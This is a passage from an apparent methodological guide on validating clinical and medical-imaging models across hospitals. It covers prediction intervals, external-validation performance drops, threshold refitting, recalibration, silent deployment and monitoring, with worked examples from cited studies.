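Suppose five hospitals test a model and get AUROCs of 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.84. The mean is 0.84. The standard deviation between sites is 0.045, so the standard error of the mean is 0.045/√5, or 0.020. For five sites, the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 2.78, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.78 to 0.90.

That interval describes the average over hospitals like these five. A sixth hospital that is considering the model cares about its own AUROC, which could be well above or below the average. The range for one new site is called a prediction interval. For k sites with a standard deviation of s between them, it is

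mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

In the example, the prediction interval is 0.84 ± 2.78 × 0.045 × √1.2, or about 0.70 to 0.98, so the model's performance at a sixth hospital could be excellent or mediocre. Testing at more sites keeps narrowing the interval for the mean, but the prediction interval can't shrink below the real differences between hospitals.

The calculation treats each site's AUROC as exact, although each is estimated from a limited number of patients. If each had a standard error of 0.0255, as with the 644 patients above, chance would account for about a third of the observed variance between sites. Removing that share gives a prediction interval of 0.72 to 0.96 for the sixth hospital's true AUROC. If each site had tested only about 220 patients, 22 of them with the condition, chance alone could produce the observed spread, and the five results would be no evidence that the hospitals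 differ.

The formula also assumes that AUROCs are normally distributed across hospitals, which is doubtful so close to the maximum of 1. Doing the same calculation on the log-odds of the AUROCs, ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), and converting back gives 0.65 to 0.94. The lower end matters most to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model, but it depends on the assumed distribution, which five sites are too few to check.

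With three sites and the same mean and standard deviation, the multiplier rises to 4.30 and the prediction interval widens to run from 0.62 to above 1. *Detection and Risk Prediction of Diabetes Related Kidney Disease Using Retinal Images*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled the internal results of three studies. It attributed 98.4% of the variation in their AUROCs to real differences between studies, but cautioned that an estimate from three studies is unreliable.

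A pooled result can therefore be precise and still be of little use to any one hospital. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* summarises a study in which researchers repeatedly left one language out of the training data and tested the model on it. Balanced accuracy was about 82% in internal testing and between 38% and 65% on the languages left out. An average across those languages would have hidden that the model did worse than guessing on at least one.

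### How much performance usually falls

Rockenschaub and colleagues reviewed 572 studies of models that warn of deterioration in intensive care patients. Only 84 (14.7%) included a test at another hospital. AUROC was on average 0.037 lower in those tests than in internal testing (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). But the changes in single studies ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, far more than chance would produce. Nearly half the models lost more than 0.05. The average loss is smaller than that share would suggest, probably because the averaging method gave less weight to small studies and extreme results.

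As in intensive care, about half of the radiology models reviewed by Yu, Mohajer and Eng in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* lost at least 0.05 in AUROC in external validation. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, the AUROC fell by at least 0.10 for 24.4% of the models and by 0.05 to 0.10 for another 24.4%. It changed little for 46.5% and rose by at least 0.05 for 4.6%.

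*Artificial intelligence in transarterial chemoembolization for hepatocellular carcinoma*, a 2026 review of models for a liver cancer treatment, reports a steeper drop in AUROC of 0.08 to 0.15 from internal to external testing. It recommends treating AUROCs from single-hospital studies as upper bounds on real-world performance. This is a sensible default, but external AUROCs are sometimes higher. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes three models for an eye cancer whose AUROCs changed from 0.864 to 0.931, 0.885 to 0.880 and 0.849 to 0.861 between internal and external testing. An increase may only mean that the outside patients were easier to classify.

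The typical drop in performance on external data is probably larger than the published figures, since groups with strong models may be more willing to test them elsewhere. Brak and colleagues raise this possibility for brain tumour studies. The mean Dice was 0.905 in studies with external validation and 0.887 in the others, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Three liver-tumour networks that failed on the same patients

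Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, asked whether a better network design protects against a change of hospital. They trained a conventional convolutional network, a transformer and a state-space network on CT scans from 103 liver cancer patients, using the same data splits and number of training rounds for each. A state-space network reads the image as a long sequence and carries a running summary along it. The researchers then applied all three networks, without adjustment, to scans from 15 patients in one outside collection and 118 in another that seven institutions had supplied.

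In cross-validation, the mean Dice was 0.685 for the convolutional network, 0.662 for the state-space network and 0.479 for the transformer. On the 15 outside patients, all three fell to between 0.255 and 0.272. In the collection of 118, the convolutional network scored 0.366, the state-space network 0.354 and the transformer about 0.22. The convolutional and state-space networks were equivalent on both collections in a test with a preset margin of 0.05.

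The networks mostly failed on the same patients. The correlation between two networks' per-patient Dice scores was between 0.84 and 0.96. Averaging their outputs did not beat the best single network, because averaging only removes errors that the networks don't share.

Tumour size explained most of the failures. When a patient's tumours totalled less than 5 mL, the networks missed them completely in 61% to 76% of cases, compared with 2% to 7% when the total was above 50 mL. Only 1.9% of the training patients had less than 5 mL of tumour, compared with 31.4% of the 118 outside patients. Size does not explain everything, because even the largest outside tumours had a mean Dice of at most 0.59, below the best internal result.

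Kutlu and colleagues also point to treatment as an explanation. They describe the training tumours as already treated with chemoembolization, which leaves dense oil in the tumour, while most of the outside tumours were untreated. But Cao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient transformer integration in nnU-Net for liver tumor segmentation*, trained on the same public collection and describe its scans as taken before treatment. If that is correct, treatment cannot explain the training tumours' higher density.

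The study also directly tested whether thresholds transfer, which is rare. It set confidence cut-offs that would accept 70% and 50% of the 15 patients, then applied them to the 118. The convolutional and state-space networks accepted 8 to 13 percentage points more patients than intended, while the transformer accepted 40.7% instead of 70%. When a 70% cut-off is set on only 15 patients, the true share accepted has a standard deviation of about 11 points from chance alone. The first two networks' results are therefore consistent with chance, but the transformer's 29-point shortfall is harder to attribute to it.

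Confidence was still useful for ranking. When the researchers kept only the 70% of the 118 patients for whom the convolutional network was most confident, the mean Dice rose from 0.366 to 0.516, and the share of complete failures fell from 28.8% to 7.2%. However, the network had drawn nothing for 22 of the 35 patients they set aside, which staff would have noticed without an uncertainty score.

The researchers left out the external patients who had no liver tumour, five in one collection and 13 in the other. The test therefore did not measure how often the networks would outline a tumour in a healthy liver, which a hospital would need to know before using them on unselected scans.

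### A 42-patient test with two answers

Cao and colleagues added a small transformer block to a standard segmentation network and compared the two versions on 42 patients from their own hospital in Inner Mongolia. They made all design choices on the public data before testing once on the 42 patients, and they chose one primary measure in advance, the difference in mean Dice for tumours. The standard network scored 0.240 and the new one 0.279, a difference of 0.039 with a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.075.

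Cao and colleagues had planned to use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the two networks' scores for each patient. It gave a p-value of 0.055, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. A paired t-test, which compares the mean difference with its standard error, gave 0.035. A group that had not chosen its test beforehand could have reported only the t-test and claimed a significant improvement. Cao and colleagues kept the planned result as the main one and called it borderline.

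The two p-values provide nearly the same evidence. Whichever test is used, the data are compatible with an improvement of anywhere from almost zero to 0.075, and neither version is good enough to use. This interval is more informative than the choice of test. The new network's advantage of 0.10 in the development data lies above it, so that estimate was probably too optimistic.

A secondary result looks stronger, but its published figures are inconsistent. Among 84 medium-sized tumours, the share detected rose from 19.0% to 28.6% (reported p = 0.021). Those percentages correspond to 16 and 24 tumours, a net gain of eight. The paper's table, however, lists 11 tumours that only the new network found and five that only the old one found, a net gain of six, and the same test on those counts would give a p-value of 0.21. If the new network had found nine tumours that the old one missed, and missed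 one that the old one found, the counts would match both the percentages and the published p-value. The table's counts may therefore be wrong, but readers can't be sure without the data for each tumour.

### A repair tested on the patients who revealed the fault

Netherton, Duprez and colleagues, in *External validation of an algorithm to detect vertebral level mislabeling*, tested a tool that labels and outlines vertebrae on CT scans for radiotherapy. A mislabelled vertebra can lead staff to treat the wrong part of the spine. The tool therefore outlines each vertebra with two separately trained sets of networks, and a third model flags the result as faulty if the outlines differ too much. Developers at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston built the tool, and the external test used scans from 81 patients in Cape Town and London. A medical physicist rated every outline as acceptable or not.

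The original tool did worse at both hospitals. The researchers noticed that in 11 of the 40 London patients it had placed thoracic vertebrae too far forward. They added a step that moves such points back towards the spinal canal and scored the adjusted tool on the same 81 patients.

The table gives their results. The last two columns follow from the reported shares of acceptable outlines and the flagging model's sensitivity and specificity.

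| Hospital and version | Vertebrae labelled correctly | Outlines acceptable | Faulty outlines flagged | All outlines flagged | Failures among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, original test | 94% | 88% | 91% | 29% | 1.5% |
| Cape Town, original | 83% | 77% | 89% | 47% | 4.8% |
| Cape Town, adjusted | 87% | 61% | 80% | 48% | 15% |
| London, original | 92% | 84% | 87% | 36% | 3.2% |
| London, adjusted | 96% | 87% | 74% | 31% | 4.9% |

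The adjustment raised labelling accuracy by four percentage points at each hospital, to a level that Netherton and colleagues consider clinically acceptable. But the flagging model then caught fewer of the faulty outlines, and about one in seven accepted outlines in Cape Town was faulty, three times as many as before. The flagging model depends on disagreement between the two outlines, and the researchers suggest that the adjustment, by moving both sets of points to the same place, can make the outlines agree when both are wrong. A test that reported only labelling accuracy would not have shown that the flagging model caught fewer errors.

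The adjusted tool's results are also no longer external, because the researchers designed the adjustment after seeing where the tool failed in these 81 patients. The adjusted tool's performance at a new hospital is still unknown.

### Different patients or a weak model

A poor external result has two possible explanations, which call for different responses. The outside patients may be of a kind that was rare in the training data, in which case the model might still be reliable for patients of more common kinds. Or the model may do worse even on patients who resemble the training group.

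Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose separating the two by giving each outside patient a similarity score:

1. They train an autoencoder on the development patients. This is a network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. The patients should be different from those used to train the prediction model.
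2. They run each outside patient through the autoencoder. It reconstructs familiar patients well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error means low similarity.
3. They set a cut-off, for example at the 90th percentile of the development patients' own errors, and call outside patients below it similar and the rest dissimilar.
4. They measure the model's performance in each group.

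Suppose the invented hospital's model has a mean Dice of 0.84 there and 0.76 at a second hospital, where 60% of patients are similar to the first hospital's. If the second hospital's mean is 0.84 in similar patients and 0.64 in dissimilar ones, the overall mean is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. The dissimilar patients then account for the whole drop, and staff could use the model on similar patients while checking every scan from the others. If the mean is 0.76 in both groups, dissimilar patients don't explain the drop, and the developers should look for overfitting or a difference in how the experts draw outlines.

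The right comparison depends on where the hospital plans to use the model. To estimate performance at the development hospitals, Azizmalayeri and colleagues reweight the outside patients so that, as a group, they resemble the development patients. To estimate performance at the new hospital, they don't reweight the patients, because the model would have to handle the unusual ones there too.

They tried the method on 10,693 patients from the five largest centres in a Dutch registry of catheter-based heart valve replacements. They held out each centre in turn, developed a simple regression model of death within 30 days on the other four, and tested it on the held-out centre. They measured performance with the Brier score, which can be broken down by subgroup in the same way as the mean Dice above.

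When hospital 1, 3 or 4 was the test site, reweighting shrank or removed the gap between internal and external performance, so differences between the patients largely explained it. A gap remained for hospital 5. Mortality there was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other four, and reweighting barely changed this difference. Patients with similar recorded characteristics apparently had a different risk of dying at hospital 5. A similarity score based on those characteristics can't detect that, or a difference in labelling.

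The Brier score was much worse in dissimilar patients at every hospital. Part of the difference may come from the measure itself, because when few patients die, the Brier score rises with the death rate even if the predictions are as good as possible. Dissimilar patients may well be sicker. The AUROC doesn't have this problem, and it also differed between the two groups.

With this method, a hospital can share its trained autoencoder instead of its patients' records. Earlier methods trained a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart, which required both datasets each time.

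Azizmalayeri and colleagues had thousands of development patients and about 15 measurements for each, and they warn that the method may not work with small samples. The invented hospital would have to train an autoencoder on whole scans from the few dozen patients it hadn't used to train the model. The 90th percentile of so few scores would be as unstable as the uncertainty thresholds discussed earlier. The second hospital would also need enough patients on each side of the cut-off to give a useful interval.

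A small hospital can get much of the benefit if it groups the outside patients by one or two features that experts expect to matter, such as tumour size or slice thickness. Kutlu and colleagues grouped patients by tumour volume and could see which ones the networks had not learned to handle from their 103 training cases.

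## Refitting the threshold with local patients

When an external test shows that a threshold does not work at a new hospital, staff there can still adapt the system in four ways, listed here from least to most invasive.

| Option | Local data needed | Can repair | Cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Labelled patients | Scores that are all too high or too low | Poor ranking |
| Adjust for disease frequency | Unlabelled scans and a reliable frequency | A changed disease frequency, and some shifts in scores | Poor ranking, or a wrong frequency |
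| Recalibrate the probabilities | Labelled patients with and without the outcome | Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | Poor ranking |
| Fine-tune the network | Many more labelled patients, in separate groups | Some of the lost ranking | Inconsistent reference labels |

### Moving the threshold

To refit a threshold, staff label some local patients, run the frozen network on them and choose a new cut-off from the results. This changes the balance between sensitivity and specificity but not the order of the scores, so it works best where the network still ranks local patients well. At Stanford, a network detected edema in only one of 121 X-rays that showed it, although its AUROC was 0.83. If its scores were normally distributed with the same spread in patients with and without edema, a well-placed threshold would have given a sensitivity and a specificity of about 0.75 each.

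Under the same assumption, the best possible threshold gives a balanced accuracy (here the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of about 0.82 for an AUROC of 0.90, 0.72 for 0.80 and 0.65 for 0.70.

Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, refitted thresholds for networks that ranked images much less accurately on new collections. They trained five standard networks on each of three public collections of retinal photographs and tested them on the other two, with three random seeds. The mean AUROC was 0.913 on the training collection and 0.702 on the others. They chose the original thresholds with Youden's index on validation images from the training collection. For the refit, they applied the same rule to a random sample of the new collection and compared both thresholds on the remaining images. They repeated this with 200 samples of 10%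 of the collection and 100 samples of each other size.

| Share of new images used to refit | Number of images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original threshold) | 0 | 0.616 |
| 5% | About 24 to 35 | 0.634 |
| 10% | 48 to 70 | 0.639 |
| 20% | About 97 to 141 | 0.644 |
| 30% | About 146 to 212 | 0.645 |

Refitting the threshold on 10% of the images raised specificity from 0.506 to 0.670 but lowered sensitivity from 0.726 to 0.609. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.015 between seeds and a 95% interval of −0.014 to 0.061. A balanced accuracy of 0.645 is about the ceiling for an AUROC of 0.70, so labelling more images would have gained almost nothing.

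The standard deviation understates how uncertain the gain would be for a hospital. It measures variation between training seeds after the researchers averaged 200 draws, whereas a hospital refits its threshold on one sample. Even after averaging, balanced accuracy fell in 7 of the 30 combinations of network, training collection and new collection.

Refitting helped most where the original threshold was worst. Networks trained on one Spanish collection, ACRIMA, labelled most healthy eyes in another, RIM-ONE DL, as glaucoma. Refitting the threshold raised specificity from 0.187 to 0.602 but lowered sensitivity from 0.917 to 0.606. The original thresholds were poor partly because 13 of the 15 networks trained on ACRIMA scored every glaucoma image in its validation set above every healthy one, so many cut-offs worked equally well there and the choice among them was arbitrary.

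In a fourth collection, G1020, the AUROC was about 0.5. Refitting on 102 images changed balanced accuracy from 0.498 to 0.496.

Rahman and colleagues call their experiment a best case because labels were available and the images for refitting and testing came from the same collection. They calculate that in a screening population where 3.5% of people have glaucoma, only about 6% of positive results at the refitted thresholds would be correct. They suggest that screening programmes choose a threshold that meets a target sensitivity instead of using Youden's index, but they did not test this.

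Adjusting the images' colours helped more than changing the threshold. When the researchers matched the colours of every photograph to those of the training collection and retrained the networks, the AUROC on new collections rose to 0.755. Balanced accuracy reached 0.664 with thresholds from the training collection and no local labels. Colour matching was one of the two best of the five methods they tried, so the gain may be somewhat overestimated.

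### Four cut-points for diabetic retinopathy

A model that grades disease needs several thresholds. In *CalibCause*, Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026) studied networks that grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. They trained the networks on two collections of retinal photographs and tested them on a third, EyePACS. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each error by the squared distance between the predicted and reference grades. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

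The main network's kappa on EyePACS was 0.524, compared with 0.746 for a version trained on all three collections. To find out how much of the gap came from misplaced boundaries between grades, the researchers calculated each image's expected grade, which is the average of the five grades weighted by their probabilities. They then fitted four cut-points to 200 labelled EyePACS images that were kept separate from the test images, and repeated this for 30 random samples.

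Refitting raised kappa to 0.597, with a standard deviation of 0.014 between samples, and closed about a third of the gap. The same procedure gained only 0.011 for the network trained on EyePACS, so most of the improvement came from correcting boundaries that differed at the new site. The researchers could not tell how much of the remaining gap of about 0.15 came from differences in the images and how much from losing two thirds of the training data.

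The benefit also varied between networks. A plain network started ahead of the main network but fell behind it after the refit, improving only from 0.547 to 0.565. Sulman and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because it rests on one collection and one training run. A hospital choosing between two models should still refit both before comparing them, since it would refit whichever one it used.

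### Adjusting for disease frequency without labels

If only the disease frequency has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction. The hospital converts each predicted probability to odds, then multiplies by the ratio of the local odds of disease to the odds in the development data. Suppose 40% of development patients had the disease and 10% of local patients do. The ratio is (0.1/0.9) / (0.4/0.6), or 1/6, so a prediction of 50% becomes 14%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recommends estimating the local frequency first, then recalibrating and resetting the decision rule.

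A simpler rule moves the threshold until the share of positive results equals the expected disease frequency. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, tested it with nine networks trained to detect pneumonia on a public collection of children's chest X-rays, whose official test images differ measurably from the training images. Thresholds chosen on validation images gave a mean balanced accuracy of 0.787 on the test images, and the frequency rule raised it to 0.863. The best possible thresholds, found using the test labels, gave 0.870, so the rule achieved 92% of the possible improvement.

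The result probably depends on using the exact frequency of pneumonia in the test images, which was 62.5%. With that frequency, a balanced accuracy of 0.863 implies a sensitivity of about 0.90 and a specificity of about 0.83, compared with averages of 0.97 and 0.60 at the original thresholds. The rule would therefore miss about one in ten children with pneumonia, instead of about one in forty.

A wrong pneumonia frequency would do more damage. If a hospital assumed that 40% of the children had pneumonia when 62.5% did, even a perfect model would miss at least 36% of cases. If it assumed 80%, at least 47% of healthy children would get a positive result. The rule needs a credible outside estimate of the frequency, which a hospital may not have, so Vangala and colleagues do not propose it for general use.

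*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tests what happens when the assumed frequency is wrong. The task was to recognise dividing cells on slides from a scanner that had supplied no training images. One rule kept the share of positive results the same as on the original scanners, where 32% to 45% of the cells were dividing. Another, EM prior adjustment, estimated the new frequency from the network's probabilities. The table gives the F1 scores of one small network.

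| Rule | Natural frequency | 20% dividing cells | 60% dividing cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 0.725 | 0.609 | 0.784 |
| Same share of positives as before | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.770 |
| EM prior adjustment | 0.552 | 0.411 | 0.705 |
| Threshold set with local labels | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.842 |

At the natural frequency, keeping the share of positives constant worked nearly as well as using labels, but at the other two frequencies it was worse than doing nothing. EM prior adjustment was always worse than doing nothing. It assumes that only the frequency of positives has changed, so it amplified the shift in scores caused by the new scanner.

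Uncertainty thresholds carry the same risk. In the earlier example, staff at the first hospital flagged 11% of predictions. At the second, where all scores were 0.05 lower, moving the threshold to flag 11% again would bring the failure rate among accepted predictions back from 7.6% to 4.0%. But at the referral hospital, where the model was wrong twice as often, flagging only 11% would raise that rate from 8.6% to about 12%. Staff can't tell from the flag rate which situation they are in, so they have to label some patients.

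### Recalibrating the probabilities

The usual method is logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) gives the formula, where p is the model's probability:

logit(new probability) = a + b × logit(p)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The intercept a raises or lowers all the risks, and a slope b below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. The hospital estimates both numbers from labelled patients, and a small sample is sometimes enough. In *MedJev* (2026), 50 labelled examples reduced the expected calibration error of predictions of death in hospital from 0.286 to about 0.03, and the AUROC did not change.

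The local sample must contain patients with and without the outcome. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) counts a recalibration as failed if its sample lacks either group. If 3% of patients have the outcome, a sample of 100 has a 5% chance of including no patients with the outcome, and a sample of 24 has a 48% chance.

Recalibration may leave every decision unchanged. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) tested a network that detects a weakly pumping heart. Its mean predicted risk in 4,092 external patients was 28.4%, although only 8.72% had the condition. Recalibration lowered the mean to 8.6%, but the researchers also converted the decision threshold to the new scale. The network therefore flagged the same patients, and its sensitivity stayed at 81.2% and its specificity at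 81.0%. Recalibration changes decisions only if the threshold stays at a fixed risk, like the 10% that surgeons use with ADNEX.

The researchers fitted this correction on patients from the original source, and it transferred because the error came mainly from the training method, which gave extra weight to patients with the condition. Corrections fitted this way can also fail. When Vangala and colleagues fitted one on validation images, the mean calibration error on the test images fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and the error rose in 9 of 26 runs.

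Changing the intercept can also change which patients have the highest entropy, because entropy in a yes/no prediction peaks at a probability of 50%. If recalibration lowers every logit by 2, a prediction of 50% becomes 12%, and one of 88% becomes 50%. Staff then have to set the uncertainty threshold again.

### Fine-tuning the network

Fine-tuning continues the network's training on local patients. It is the only one of the four options that can restore lost ranking, but it needs the most data. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes an ultrasound model for measuring a fetus's head that researchers adapted to a cheap handheld probe. Fine-tuning on very few local images made the measurements worse. With more images, the error fell by about 0.75 mm each time their number doubled. With 18 patients, the smallest improvement the study could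 detect was about 3 mm, which would take four doublings, or 16 times as many images.

Developers can fine-tune a model with less data by changing only part of the network. In *Ischemic Stroke Segmentation and Net Water Uptake Quantification on Multicenter Non-Contrast CT* (2026), researchers froze most of a stroke model's weights and fine-tuned the rest on 11 cases from one source and 75 from another. They chose the training settings by cross-validation on those cases, then tested the model on 46 and 74 other cases.

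Fine-tuning also changes the uncertainty scores, so staff have to set the threshold again. The hospital therefore needs three separate groups of patients, as the original developers did.

### Testing the refitted threshold

Refitting the threshold on a few patients brings back the small-sample problem. If the second hospital finds only two failed outlines and sets the new threshold just low enough to flag both, that threshold will miss a third of later failures on average.

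A refitted threshold may still be better than the old one, which caught only 26% of wrong predictions where scores were 0.05 lower. A hospital where the old threshold already works well has much less to gain from refitting and could easily end up with a worse threshold.

*Beyond Agreement* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how unpredictable small refits can be, although its task was to find names of diseases, genes and chemicals in biomedical texts. The target was 95% precision, meaning that 95% of the accepted names should be correct. In a collection about diseases, refitting on 100 documents raised the share of correct names accepted from 10% to 74%, but precision fell from 98% to 89%. In a collection about genes, the same refit lowered the share of correct names accepted from 42% to 2%. Precision fell from 77% to 54%, with a standard deviation of 38 points across three runs.

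Staff have to test a refit on other local patients to find out whether it worked. *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast cancer screening, set the threshold on 20% of an external dataset and applied it once to the other 80%. *Integrating Deep PPG Representations and Digital Biomarkers for Aortic Stenosis Detection* (2026) also used 20% of the new patients to adapt models that detect a narrowed heart valve, then tested both the original and adapted models on the remaining 80%, which shows whether the adaptation helped.

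A hospital with 100 labelled patients can use them more efficiently with five-fold cross-validation, refitting only the threshold in each round. Differences between the five thresholds roughly show how stable the refit is. Staff then install a threshold set on all 100 patients. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) describes a similar check that uses 200 random draws of the refitting slides.

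### Five hand-picked patients

Researchers can keep the two groups separate and still get a misleading result if they choose the refitting patients by hand. *Foundation-model-based multi-label phenotyping of combined hyperkinetic movement disorders* (Cif, Souei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies eight types of involuntary movement on video. The team trained it on 25 adults and applied it to 12 children and 20 other adults. In each new group, they used five patients to refit only the last step, which combines the scores from short stretches of video and applies a threshold for each movement type.

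Clinicians chose the five patients before seeing any results. They wanted the group to include every movement type, and preferred patients on whom the raters agreed and whose whole body was visible on the video. The researchers tested the system on the remaining patients using the Jaccard index, the number of movement types reported by both the system and the clinicians divided by the number reported by either.

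For the seven remaining children, the index was 0.929 when the researchers counted only judgements on which all five raters agreed. They then repeated the analysis with all 792 possible sets of five children. The median was 0.690, and 90% of the sets gave between 0.51 and 0.81. The set the clinicians chose gave a result at the very top of the distribution. The published 95% interval for that result, 0.79 to 1.00, excludes the median because it accounts for the choice of test patients but not the choice of patients for refitting.

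Another hospital that labels five patients should therefore expect a result closer to 0.69. It probably can't reach 0.93 by following the same criteria, since the range of movement types in a set and the agreement between its raters barely predicted the result. Video quality may have mattered, but the researchers did not include it in that analysis. The choice of five patients also determines which patients remain for the test, so a set can score well partly because the remaining patients are easier.

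The adults' results are weaker evidence. When the researchers counted a movement type as present if either rater saw it, the clinicians' set gave an index of 0.811, compared with a median of 0.642 for 2,000 random sets. Shuffling the clinicians' labels among the patients gave a median of 0.66, so a typical refit was no better than chance. Refitting raised tremor detections from 1 to 11 of the 15 test patients, but every adult in the group had tremor, so a system that always reported it would have found all 15 cases.

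Refitting the threshold did not improve the detection of myoclonus (brief muscle jerks), whichever patients were used. The system's AUROC for myoclonus was only 0.42 in cross-validation on the training group, and balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50 in both new groups after refitting. Cif and colleagues attribute the poor detection to the system's ten-second summaries, which average out the jerks.

A hospital that refits a threshold should use consecutive or randomly chosen patients, including those with poor scans and those whose cases experts disagree about, because the threshold will have to work for them too.

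## Deciding whether the model can be used on patients

A refitted threshold that passes its local test has been shown to work only on past patients. Before staff rely on the model, the hospital has to find out whether the software works on scans as they arrive and how clinicians respond to its output. The safest way to do this is in stages, in a fixed order.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal that earlier stages can't |
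|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Developers score the frozen model on held-back patients and calculate an interval | Whether the model works on new patients from the same source |
| External test | Other hospitals run the frozen model and thresholds | Dependence on the first hospital's scanners, patients or labelling |
| Local validation | The adopting hospital runs the model on its own past patients | A threshold or flag rate that is wrong for this hospital |
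| Silent period | The model runs on every new scan and nobody acts on the output | Missing or wrong inputs, delays, and kinds of scan that the archive sample left out |
| Limited start | One team uses the output and checks flagged cases and a sample of accepted ones | How clinicians respond, and how much work the system saves or creates |
| Monitoring | Staff track a few measures against preset limits | Changes after the start, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients |

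Before each stage, the hospital should write down the result it would need to continue. Suppose it requires the lower end of the interval for the share of acceptable outlines to be at least 0.80. The invented model produced acceptable outlines for 22 of 24 patients, which gives a lower end of 0.74, so it fails. With 44 of 48, the same proportion, the lower end would be 0.80 and the model would pass.

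A hospital that built a model only for its own patients can treat its internal test as local validation, provided the test patients are recent. It could skip the external test, but might then miss that the model relies on a link between a particular scanner and the disease, as the hip fracture network did. Such a model would no longer work well if the hospital replaced the scanner.

### The silent period

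During a silent period, the software processes every new scan and records its output, while clinicians treat patients as usual without seeing it. Local validation normally uses archived scans, and the person selecting them tends to leave out incomplete or wrongly formatted ones, which the silent period includes. Staff may discover that the imaging system sends the wrong series for some patients, or that results arrive after the radiographer has finished the outline by hand.

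Checking for faults and measuring the flag rate can both be done without labels. A fault that affects one scan in 50 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 149 scans (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95), which a department with 100 scans a month would collect in about six weeks. Measuring a flag rate of about 11% to within 3 percentage points takes 418 patients, by the earlier calculation, or just over four months in the same department.

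To measure the failure rate, experts have to outline a random sample of scans from the silent trial without seeing the model's outlines. This is the last chance to get reference outlines that the model has not influenced. Once staff start correcting the model's outlines, the finished ones will resemble the model's simply because staff started from them.

In their 2023 commentary *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues recommend testing a model on historical data and then running it silently. Where no historical data exist, as with COVID-19 early in the pandemic, they suggest starting with the silent run. They would then fine-tune the model on data from that run, and they argue that even a small amount of local data can help. But the hospital can't test the fine-tuned model on the same patients, so it would have to extend the silent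 run. Fine-tuning on very few images can also make a model worse, as happened with the fetal ultrasound model.

### A limited start

The silent period does not show how people respond to the model's output. They may overlook errors they would never have made themselves because the outline looks plausible, or redraw good outlines and lose the time the model was meant to save. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the US FDA therefore separates the performance of the model alone from that of clinicians using it. For software that helps clinicians interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the software.

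In a limited rollout, one team uses the model and reviews every case the uncertainty threshold flags. The team also has to review a random sample of the accepted cases to estimate how many failures the threshold misses.

Suppose the model behaves as it did at the first hospital in the worked example, and the team processes 1,000 scans. The software flags 109 of them, and 64 of those are failures. The team also reviews a random 100 of the 891 accepted outlines and finds four failures, or 4%. That rate implies about 36 failures among all 891, so the threshold caught 64 of about 100 failures. But the Wilson interval for four out of 100 runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, or 14 to 88 accepted failures, so the threshold could have caught anywhere from 42% to 82% of all failures.

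It is safer to review every accepted outline at the start and reduce the sample later. If 100 scans a month produce 89 accepted outlines and the team finds no failures in the first month, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3.3%. With a sample of 18 a month, the team would need more than three months without a failure to get the limit down to 5%.

### Monitoring, and when to pause

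The flag rate is the easiest measure to monitor because it needs no labels. If the normal rate is 11% and the department has 100 scans a month, it could investigate any month in which staff flag three or fewer scans, or 21 or more. If the system hasn't changed, the monthly count would reach one of these limits by chance about once in 14 years.

These limits would reveal some of the earlier examples much sooner than others. If every score rises by 0.05, staff flag about 33% of scans, and the department would almost certainly notice in the first month. If every score falls by 0.05, they flag 3%. The flag rate then has a 65% chance of crossing the lower limit in any given month, so the department would probably notice within two months. If the disease becomes more common and the model is wrong twice as often, the flag rate rises only to 17%. It would then cross the upper limit in about one month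 in six, even though the failure rate among accepted outlines has more than doubled, from 4.0% to 8.6%.

The team can detect that kind of change reliably only by checking labelled cases, and detection is slow with small samples. Suppose the team reviews 20 accepted outlines a month and pauses the system if it finds seven or more failures in a quarter. If the failure rate is still 4%, the chance of a needless pause is about 1% per quarter, but if the rate has risen to 8.6%, the chance of a pause is only about 25%. The team could detect the rise sooner by reviewing more outlines or by setting a stricter limit, though a stricter limit would cause more needless pauses.

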